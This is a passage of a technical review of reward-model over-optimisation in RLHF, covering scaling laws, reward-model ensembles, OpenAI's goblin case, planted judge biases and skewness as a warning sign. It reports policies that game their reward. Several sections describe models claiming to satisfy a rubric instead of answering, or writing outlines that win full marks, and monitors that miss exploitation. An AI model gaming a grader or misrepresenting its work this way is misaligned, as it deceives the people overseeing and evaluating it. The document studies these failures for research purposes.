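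At β = 0.1, a policy that made the same gain in quality without changing its style would gain 0.19 in true value instead of 0.06. But it would gain only 0.05 instead of 0.17 on the objective that training maximises (reward minus the KL penalty). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that, in general, the optimal policy is unique and any other policy scores lower on this objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimum.

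The example also shows how training moves a policy outside the reward model's data. At β = 0.05, half of the trained policy's answers have a level of style that only about 1 in 1,500 of the reference policy's answers reach. If the preference data came from the reference policy, a collection of 10,000 answers would include about seven that extreme. Most comparisons would be between answers with ordinary amounts of style, where the harm from extra style is very hard to detect. An answer with style one standard deviation above the average loses 0.05 points of true value, which would change its chance of winning by only about one percentage point. The reward model may therefore fit this data well and still score most of the trained policy's answers incorrectly.

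Real features are seldom independent. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the change in the average of any property of an answer equals the property's covariance with exp(reward/β) among the reference policy's answers, divided by the average of exp(reward/β). If features are normally distributed, a feature also moves when it correlates with something else that the reward model rewards. If style and quality had a 0.3 correlation among the policy's answers, style would move by 1.9 at β = 0.1 instead of 1.6. Even a style to which the reward model gave no weight would move by 0.3.

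The policy depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies, as *Reward Bias Substitution* points out. A test of ranking accuracy therefore can't distinguish a reward model that leads to the first column of the table from one that leads to the second.

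### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured a curve of this shape in 2022. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the source of truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold score of its answers.

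They found that the gold score depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The formula differed between the two ways of optimising:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − γ log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and γ describes how strongly it then bends downwards. (Gao and colleagues write β for γ, but β here is the weight of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted best, and they note that it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

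The illustration above gives the same formula as best-of-n, with α at 0.146 and γ at 0.074. The match follows from the assumption that harm grows with the square of style, so it isn't independent evidence. But it does show that a small weight on a feature that is harmless in moderation is enough to produce a curve like theirs.

Both formulas imply that a developer who stops only when the policy is no better than the original has gone far past the point where true quality peaks. For best-of-n, the peak comes at a quarter of the KL divergence at which quality returns to its original level, and for reinforcement learning it comes at about a seventh.

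Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all of them, so the improvement came from a smaller γ, which made the decline later and gentler. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

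#### Why the score falls

Random error in the reward model wouldn't by itself explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed. Some of the selection then goes to lucky noise, but true quality still rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the learned reward:

fraction = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

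If the two variances are equal, each extra point of reward brings half a point of quality, and quality never falls. (Errors with heavier tails can behave differently, as the next section explains.)

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their example is a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers are better, which then keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. But they did not measure length or any other style feature here, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

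If the reward model errs because the answers are unfamiliar, collecting new comparisons during training should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add γ · d · log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and γ stay the same in every round, which they did not test. In *From Lists to Emojis*, the same biased reward model scored the answers in all three rounds of DPO, and formatting increased.

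#### What later work changed

The initial rise in proportion to d now has a simple explanation. Aouad and colleagues model optimisation as choosing among answers whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true value ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The K in the formula gives the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The M adds the dependence on data, for which the earlier paper had found no clean formula. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and beyond a certain K there is nothing more to learn from them about which answer to choose.

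In this model, a comparison between two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, which makes them useful but also lets them give a bonus to bullet points in an answer that no annotator has seen. The bound describes the best gain that any policy could achieve and levels off, whereas a policy that relies on bad generalisation can get worse.

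Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, so the pattern isn't limited to the small GPT-3 models of 2022.

The effect of the KL penalty is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that it did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. But Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance, though reaching that distance may take more training steps.

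### Reward models that agree until the policy moves

If reward models are wrong mainly about unfamiliar answers, several of them might be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement might reveal the errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, using preference data from people instead of a gold model. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each one saw. They then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

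On new comparisons from the same data, all 25 reward models did about equally well. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, chose the preferred summary 71.4% of the time (standard deviation 0.8 points) and the preferred dialogue answer 69.2% of the time (standard deviation 0.6 points). But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Each scored its own choices much higher than the others did, and this gap persisted in larger models. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

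Reward models gave higher scores to each other's chosen responses when they were built on the same language model, evidently because they shared some of its errors. The two reward models that Bai and colleagues used to detect over-optimisation were trained on different comparisons but had the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that such a check may therefore underestimate over-optimisation.

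#### What averaging can remove

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't give these models a common zero point, so the median of their raw scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

They then compared single reward models with ensembles of five. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models built on the same language model, and 90% for five built on different ones. During reinforcement learning with a single reward model, the larger model's score often fell while the training reward rose. With ensembles built on different language models, this happened only when the reward models were the smallest size.

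The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. A separate language model, not trained on the preference data, also judged the ensembles' answers to be better, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation. An earlier study by Coste and colleagues reached more favourable conclusions about ensembles, but it used artificial labels.

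Averaging reward models helps when their errors differ. If five reward models give a style weights of 0.06, 0.11, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.26, a policy trained on their average of 0.16 avoids the largest weight, but still moves its style by 1.6 at β = 0.1. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement helps with features that the models weight differently, but has no effect on a style to which all five give the same weight.

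Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists, much the same as after training against any one of three of the ensemble's five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied far more from the original post. A reward for factual accuracy instead made another set of summaries shorter, with numbers left out, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has less room for error.

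The lists are surprising because the data showed no obvious preference for them, but a preference too small to notice could be enough to produce them. Suppose 8% of the reference policy's answers were lists and β was 0.1. Raising the share of lists to 50% would take a score gap of about 0.24, which means a list would beat an answer without one 56% of the time. About 9% of preferred answers and 7% of rejected ones would then be lists, both close to "roughly 8%". The reward models may also have inherited the preference from pretraining or extended it from some related feature, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

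Training five language models from scratch takes a lot of computation, so later researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including reward models that share most of a network and differ only in their final layers, and methods that average the weights of several models into one. These save computation by starting from a common language model, which is also the source of many of the errors the reward models share.

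### Goblins in ChatGPT

A policy can also carry a rewarded style into situations where nothing rewards it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a case in its own products. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly as playful metaphors. OpenAI did not consider these increases especially alarming.

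The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

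To find the rest, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

OpenAI does not specify how it built this signal. It may have been a reward model trained on comparisons, a language model with written instructions or something else, so the case doesn't show that the bias came from human preferences for goblins. The 76.2% figure gives only the direction of the difference, not its size. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the signal may have rewarded that playfulness rather than the word. Comparing the scores of answers before and after removing only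 the creatures would have separated the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters for the policy, because rewarding either would make goblins more common.

#### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

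The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. On prompts where mentioning goblins isn't rewarded, the optimal policy mentions them exactly as often as the reference policy does. But an actual policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in one context can make it more likely in others. A developer who checks the effects of a reward only where it applies would miss its effects elsewhere.

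OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers sometimes use a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning of the next model. If the rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns to imitate them before its reinforcement learning begins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

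A KL penalty does little to prevent this loop, because it penalises divergence from a reference policy that, after such fine-tuning, already produces text about goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. OpenAI did not publish a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. Still, the concentration of mentions, the higher scores and the parallel increases all point to the Nerdy reward as the source.

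### Planting a preference in a judge

In a deployed product, it is hard to tell which preference a policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both observable by planting the preference themselves. One language model graded each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a chosen feature. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the total but tracked the rubric grade separately.

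They planted preferences for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They tested each of the four on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The policy exploited the preference in six of the eight settings. The table gives the training step at which the feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the total reward had clearly separated from the original grade.

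| Planted preference | VerInstruct: step | VerInstruct: odds ratio | HealthBench: step | HealthBench: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing | not exploited | – | 68 | 1.02 |
| Format | 301 | 0.86 | not exploited | – |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of seeing the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. On both sets of tasks, the policy exploited preferences with higher odds ratios sooner. This fits the covariance result, because rewarding good answers also rewards whatever tends to accompany them. Self-praise was initially more common in unsuccessful answers, so the reward for doing the task well suppressed it for hundreds of steps. There were only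 six runs, but the researchers found the same order when they changed the size of the bonus.

They suspect that the policy didn't exploit the other two preferences because the features were too rare on those tasks, and that it might have discovered them with more training. In the earlier formula, a feature that almost never appears has almost no variance, so training has little to select. A reward model's bias may therefore be harmless with one policy or set of prompts but exploited with another.

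How quickly a policy exploits a bonus also depends on how well it can produce the rewarded feature. Once exploitation had begun, the format spread much more slowly than the other features. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The share of answers with the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The optimal policy would use the format more with a larger bonus, but a real policy first has to learn how to produce it.

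Exploitation also kept the policy from learning some of what it could have. Training without a planted preference raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, and with bonuses for particular words and for blessings, it rose only to 44.4 and 43.2. The last two policies still scored slightly higher than the starting model, so a developer who compared them only with that model might not have noticed that they had exploited a style.

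The researchers also tested whether a monitor could find the onset without access to the original grades. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three of the six runs, even with access to the total reward. An agent that compared early answers with late ones found it in all six, with an average error of 20 steps. A single answer with a blessing looks normal, so the problem becomes visible only when nearly every answer has one.

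### Answers that claim to satisfy the rubric

The judge in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned out to have a preference that nobody had deliberately introduced. The paper studied how best to prepare a model for training on rubric rewards. In the baseline, a larger model saw the rubric for each question and wrote answers intended to score as highly as possible. A smaller model first learned to imitate those answers without seeing the rubric, then trained by reinforcement learning on scores from a judge that did see it.

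On a set of science questions, the baseline policy increasingly described good answers instead of giving them. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it stated that its answer contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A policy prepared by another method wrote out the formulas and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers as containing claims of this kind. The researchers had the same judge regrade these answers, but told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instruction, and checking the quotations lowered the score by another 0.02. The judge could therefore recognise most of the empty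 claims when told to look for them.

For the other method, on-policy distillation, the search flagged 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This method also uses a larger model that sees the rubric, but the smaller model writes its own answers and learns the larger model's probabilities for each next token. It therefore never copies a complete answer written to please a judge. The researchers suggest that the baseline first learned to claim compliance through imitation, and that reinforcement learning then made such claims more common. That would resemble the reuse of answers that mentioned goblins.

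The problem persisted in another run, where the larger model was told only to write a complete answer using the rubric, not to maximise the score. The policy trained from these answers began to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed what an answer should include and again got full marks. By step 896, a search for such lists flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

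The regraded scores are an imperfect measure of quality. The researchers regraded only the flagged answers, so the small drop for the other method doesn't show that the stricter instruction is fair to honest answers. In their main comparison, a different judge graded every answer strictly, and the gap between the methods was much smaller: 0.682 against 0.735 for 3-billion-parameter models, and 0.815 against 0.829 for 7-billion-parameter models. The baseline's performance evidently depends on the run, the stage of training or the judge.

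By step 600, the judge's scores could also do little to correct the habit. The training method samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers got full marks, so the rubric score did not favor answers that contained a derivation over answers that only claimed to contain one.

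## What a right-skewed distribution of rewards shows

A developer who watches only the average reward during training can't tell whether the answers are improving or the policy has found something that the reward model overrates. If a few answers start to score far above the rest, the distribution of scores becomes right-skewed, which may be a sign that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

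Skewness measures the asymmetry of a distribution:

skewness = average of ((r − mean) / standard deviation)³

Skewness is calculated by cubing each score's deviation from the mean, which keeps the deviation's sign and gives extreme scores the most weight. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, and a long tail of high values makes the skewness positive. Adding a constant to every score or doubling every score doesn't change the skewness.

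Some researchers call left-skewed distributions "right-skewed". *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025), which scores machine translations with a reward model, uses the term for scores that mostly fall between 4 and 6, with a few far lower. By the standard definition, these scores are left-skewed because the long tail is on the left.

A right-skewed distribution isn't necessarily heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2 but a light tail, while Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has heavy tails on both sides and a skewness of 0. Researchers can calculate the skewness of a sample, but the sample can only suggest whether the distribution has a heavy tail, because that depends on the probabilities of arbitrarily high scores.

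### Which scores to compare

The scores might come from one answer to each of many prompts, from many answers to one prompt, or from different stages of training. Scores across prompts are the easiest to collect, but adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the reward model's loss, so some prompts can score higher than others for no meaningful reason. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, except that 5% of prompts happen to score 5 points higher than the rest, the skewness is about 1.7 before any training. Subtracting the reference policy's average score on each prompt removes this effect.

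Comparing answers to a single prompt avoids the problem but requires many answers. Chance typically shifts the skewness by about 0.08 with 1,000 answers, but by about 0.75 with eight, a common number in reinforcement learning. *EvoRS* (2026), which revises reward functions during training, relies mainly on the spread of scores within a prompt and uses the variance across all scores only as a basic check.

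Pooling scores from different training steps is the least informative way to build the distribution. If the reward stays flat for most of a run and then climbs, the pooled scores have a right tail whatever caused the climb. It is more useful to score answers to the same prompts at several steps and compare the distributions.

### A long tail after pattern collapse

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters using ordinary PPO. The reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be correspondingly better. The policy had settled into particular patterns that earned unusually high scores, a failure the researchers call pattern collapse.

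On a random set of prompts similar to the training prompts, the distribution of the reward model's scores stayed the same while training was stable and grew a long tail after pattern collapse. The collapsed policy's answers were longer and had lower perplexity, and its KL divergence from the reference policy was higher.

In the Chinese test comparisons where the reward model disagreed most with annotators, it gave higher scores to notably longer answers, which tended to contain invented facts. For a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, it gave the higher score to a longer biography with the wrong birthplace and date of birth. This fault could have contributed to the distribution's right tail, but the researchers don't trace the tail to length or any other style.

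This is direct evidence that a tail can accompany exploitation, but it comes from one setup and includes no skewness value. The tail also appeared after the collapse, so it wasn't an early warning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the best policy comes from before the collapse. They also suggest that different prompts have different upper limits on reward. If so, some of the tail may come from prompts on which the reward could still rise after it had levelled off on others.

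#### Clipping and penalties

The researchers then tried to make PPO more stable. One method subtracts the batch average from each reward, divides by the standard deviation and clips the result to between −δ and δ. They tried a δ as low as 0.3. If rewards are normally distributed, only about 24% fall within 0.3 standard deviations of the average, so the rest become exactly 0.3 or −0.3. An answer with an extremely high score then gets no more reward than one that is slightly above average.

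Clipping kept training stable for a while, but the warning signs kept increasing, and the researchers infer that longer training would still have led to collapse. This is probably because an overrated pattern still receives the maximum reward, even if that maximum is small. Looser clipping led to higher rewards, but not necessarily to more favourable human judgements. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation without clipping made little difference.

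A per-token KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 worked better. It kept training stable for longer, and the answers improved even though the KL divergence stayed close to zero. A bonus for varied output could also work, but changing its threshold by 10% made training fail. The final recipe, PPO-max, combines clipped rewards and a KL penalty with several other changes, and ran stably for 10,000 steps.

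Fu and colleagues later found that lowering the maximum reward, or raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, improved the policy's win rate. But clipping removes the tail from the rewards used in training, so a developer who wants to measure skewness has to keep the raw scores.

### How a trick creates a tail and then removes it

A simple model shows why a tail appears. Suppose a small share ε of the reference policy's answers uses a trick that adds b points to the score. The trick might be an apology, for example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give apologies high scores, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. By the formula for the optimal policy, the share of answers with the trick becomes

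p = ε · e^(b/β) / (1 − ε + ε · e^(b/β))

Suppose also that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, both among answers with the trick and among those without it. Training raises the average of each group by 1/β, which doesn't affect the shape of the combined distribution. Its skewness therefore depends only on p and b:

skewness = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)b³ / (1 + p(1 − p)b²)^(3/2)

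With ε at 0.001 and b at 5, the results are:

| β | Answers with the trick | Skewness | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 13% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.72 | 51% | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 96% | −1.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 12.5 |

Skewness reaches 1.0 when only about one answer in 80 uses the trick, so in this example it is an early signal. It disappears when half the answers use the trick, because the distribution then has two humps of equal size. When 96% of answers use it, the few without it form a tail on the left. Once nearly every answer uses it, the distribution is as symmetric as it would be without the trick, so a developer who measured skewness only at the end of training would find nothing unusual.

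The signal also depends on the trick being rare and the bonus being large. With a 5-point bonus, skewness peaks when about 6% of answers use the trick. If the share starts above that, skewness falls as the trick spreads, until most answers use it. With a bonus of 0.64 points, enough to make a list win 65.5% of comparisons, skewness never exceeds 0.03. Many style preferences measured in preference data are no larger than this, and many of the styles are already common. Skewness is therefore better suited to finding rare flaws in a reward model than to finding a general preference for lists.

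As 1/β increases, the optimal policy's average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of its rewards, and that variance changes at a rate equal to the skewness times the cube of the standard deviation. If the distribution is right-skewed, weakening the KL penalty a little further will therefore make the average reward climb faster, but the skew doesn't show whether the answers deserve that reward.

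### Tails without exploitation, and exploitation without a tail

Suppose the "trick" is instead a correct solution to a hard maths problem, which the reference policy finds once in 1,000 attempts and the reward model rightly scores 5 points higher. Every number in the table would stay the same. A policy that improves a lot on some prompts and very little on others also produces a right tail across prompts.

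The left tail late in training is equally ambiguous. The scores that Tan and Monz describe were left-skewed because the translations came from good systems and most of them scored high. The scores of a policy that uses a trick in 96% of its answers have a similar shape.

Reward model scores can be right-skewed before anyone trains a policy on them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments and pieces of code. All ten distributions were right-skewed, with skewness from 0.07 to 1.76, and scores were also right-skewed when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever.

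Christian and colleagues point out that a right skew may be appropriate, because reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward and so depends most on distinctions among high-scoring answers. Most tokens are also bad answers to either question, so even a perfect scorer might give high scores to only a few. Skewness varied between closely related models, from 0.88 in one version of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to 0.07 in another. Any threshold for a warning would therefore have to be set relative to the scores that the same reward model gives the reference policy's answers.

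Exploitation can also occur without producing a right tail. In the earlier example with quality and style, the rewards were normally distributed and training only shifted them upwards, so skewness stays at 0 for every β, even when the answers are worse than before training. Length can also vary continuously, so a policy that gradually writes longer answers may never produce a separate group of high scores.

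A policy may also settle on bad answers that don't score especially high. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained a model to combine a few numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Without a KL penalty, the model's performance quickly fell to zero, and late in training it tended to repeat incorrect answers with moderate to high rewards. In the printed examples, answers marked incorrect score between 1.4 and 4.2, compared with 6.0 and 8.9 for those marked correct. A search for unusually high scores would have missed those incorrect answers.

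### When heavy tails defeat the KL penalty

A heavy tail is a more serious problem than skewness, at least in theory. The formula for the optimal policy divides by the reference policy's average of exp(reward/β). If the rewards are heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every β, so there is no optimal policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can then fail completely. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

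"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed but quality is light-tailed, some policies with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero have an arbitrarily high average reward but almost no gain in true quality.

To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. Each of those answers scores more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is at most about

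(c/t) · log(1 / P(score > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. Suppose the original probability of a score above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. When t is 1,000, the construction makes one answer in 100 score above t, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. When t is one million, it makes one answer in 100,000 score above t, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the tail is exponential instead, the same construction gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

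The policy hardly differs from the reference policy, so its ordinary answers are no better. All of the extra reward comes from a few answers that the reward model scores far too high.

When rewards are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of quality, like the random noise in the previous section, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

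#### What tested reward models look like

Real answers have a maximum length, so their scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore asked whether a heavy-tailed distribution fits the scores over the range they take. They tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a slight right skew. Its scores for the Llama texts had a left skew, so the direction of skew depends on the source of the text.

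Sampling seldom finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so better ones may exist. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments used constructed heavy-tailed rewards.

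Kwa and colleagues think over-optimisation occurs with ordinary reward models because errors depend on quality, which breaks the assumption of independence. Light tails don't explain it. In their example, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers exactly if they are more than one standard deviation from the average, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of all the others. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the most extreme scores come almost entirely from answers in that middle range whose scores include a lot of noise. Average quality is about 0.74 among answers that score above 1, but only about 0.34 among those that score above 3. It never exceeds 1, however high the threshold, whereas with independent errors it would rise without limit. (The paper gives zero as the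 limit of average quality at high thresholds, but for the example as stated it is 1, because better answers need less noise to reach a given score.) The rewards in this example are symmetric, with a skewness of 0.

Limiting the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, since a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail, but it can also introduce a new error. The researchers give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards are clipped, it has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

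### Comparison with other warning signs

No published experiment appears to test skewness itself as a monitor by measuring how often it detects exploitation and how often it raises a false alarm. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closest. It compares the whole distributions of the learned reward and a gold reward, because comparing only the averages misses the long tail. This requires a gold model, which developers don't have in practice. The paper applies this method to repeated rounds of collecting new preference comparisons and retraining the reward model. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but some remained after four.

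Other signs have more experimental support, though each can miss exploitation or mistake an improvement for it:

| Warning sign | Exploitation it can miss | Harmless change it can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness of scores | Small bonuses for common styles, or a trick in nearly every answer | Large improvements on some prompts |
| Answer length | Flattery, excessive caution and other habits that add few words | Useful extra detail |
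| KL divergence | Wider use of a style that is already common | Any learning that changes the answers |
| Second reward model | Errors that both models share | Real differences in what the two models measure |
| Unusual internal representations | Styles the reference policy already uses | Good answers of a new kind |

Zheng and colleagues recommend watching length, perplexity and KL divergence, which they found more informative than the reward or the training loss. But early in training, length and perplexity changed in much the same way under all their methods, including the stable ones, so those early changes couldn't show which runs would collapse.

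Answer length can also change too late to warn of a problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information and answer questions. Its reward included separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format, and was not a learned preference model. By step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Answer length got out of control only at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum length didn't prevent another collapse, because the fault was in the reward. Length may give no warning at all if developers penalise it. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a length penalty could still exploit the reward with overly cautious answers.

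KL divergence rises steadily in the trick example, while skewness disappears. But KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change was good. Training at β = 0.5 would produce a KL divergence of 2 nats even without the trick. A large shift in style can also produce only a small KL divergence. Raising the share of lists from 8% to 50%, as happened in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, requires only about 0.6 nats if nothing else changes.

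A second reward model is the only sign in the table that gives another estimate of quality. If the second model gave the trick no bonus but otherwise agreed with the first, their average gains would differ by 0.6 points at β = 1 and 4.8 points at β = 0.5. This gap would remain when skewness returned to zero. *MEND* (2026) shows such a gap in image generation. Training on a model that rates how attractive images look raised that model's score from 5.2 to 9.7, while the scores from all the other evaluators collapsed. When the same method used PickScore as the reward instead, the other evaluators' scores mostly levelled off.

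*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the reward model's internal representations to find unusual answers. It measures how far each answer's representation lies from those of the policy's answers before reinforcement learning, then calculates the share of answers whose distance would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If a stylistic trick were visible in the representations, this share would rise as the policy used the trick more and, unlike skewness, stay high. But the method flags new answers, including some that are better.

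These numbers don't show what the policy is exploiting, so someone still has to read the answers, preferably starting with the highest-scoring ones. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that this can reveal the problem before training begins, although its policy learned from a larger model's token probabilities rather than a preference reward model. The researchers sorted the untrained policy's answers into ten groups by the score the larger model's signal gave them. The top group was almost never correct, and its answers were unusually long and repetitive. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common. Excluding them from the training signal let the policy recover, and starting from a policy prepared on cleaner answers prevented the collapse.

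## Whether reward scores are calibrated, and where calibration fails

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 2 points predicts that about 88% of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Enough votes from annotators can test this prediction. A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs with a predicted probability of 88%, people choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

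Researchers also use "calibration" in other senses. Bharadwaj and colleagues call a reward model miscalibrated when its preferences between responses that differ in style depart from the majority's, and Leng and colleagues measure the calibration of a policy's stated confidence. "Post-hoc reward calibration" means adjusting the scores of a finished reward model, for instance to cancel the effect of length. A reward model can do well by any of these standards and still imply the wrong preference probabilities.

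### Measuring calibration

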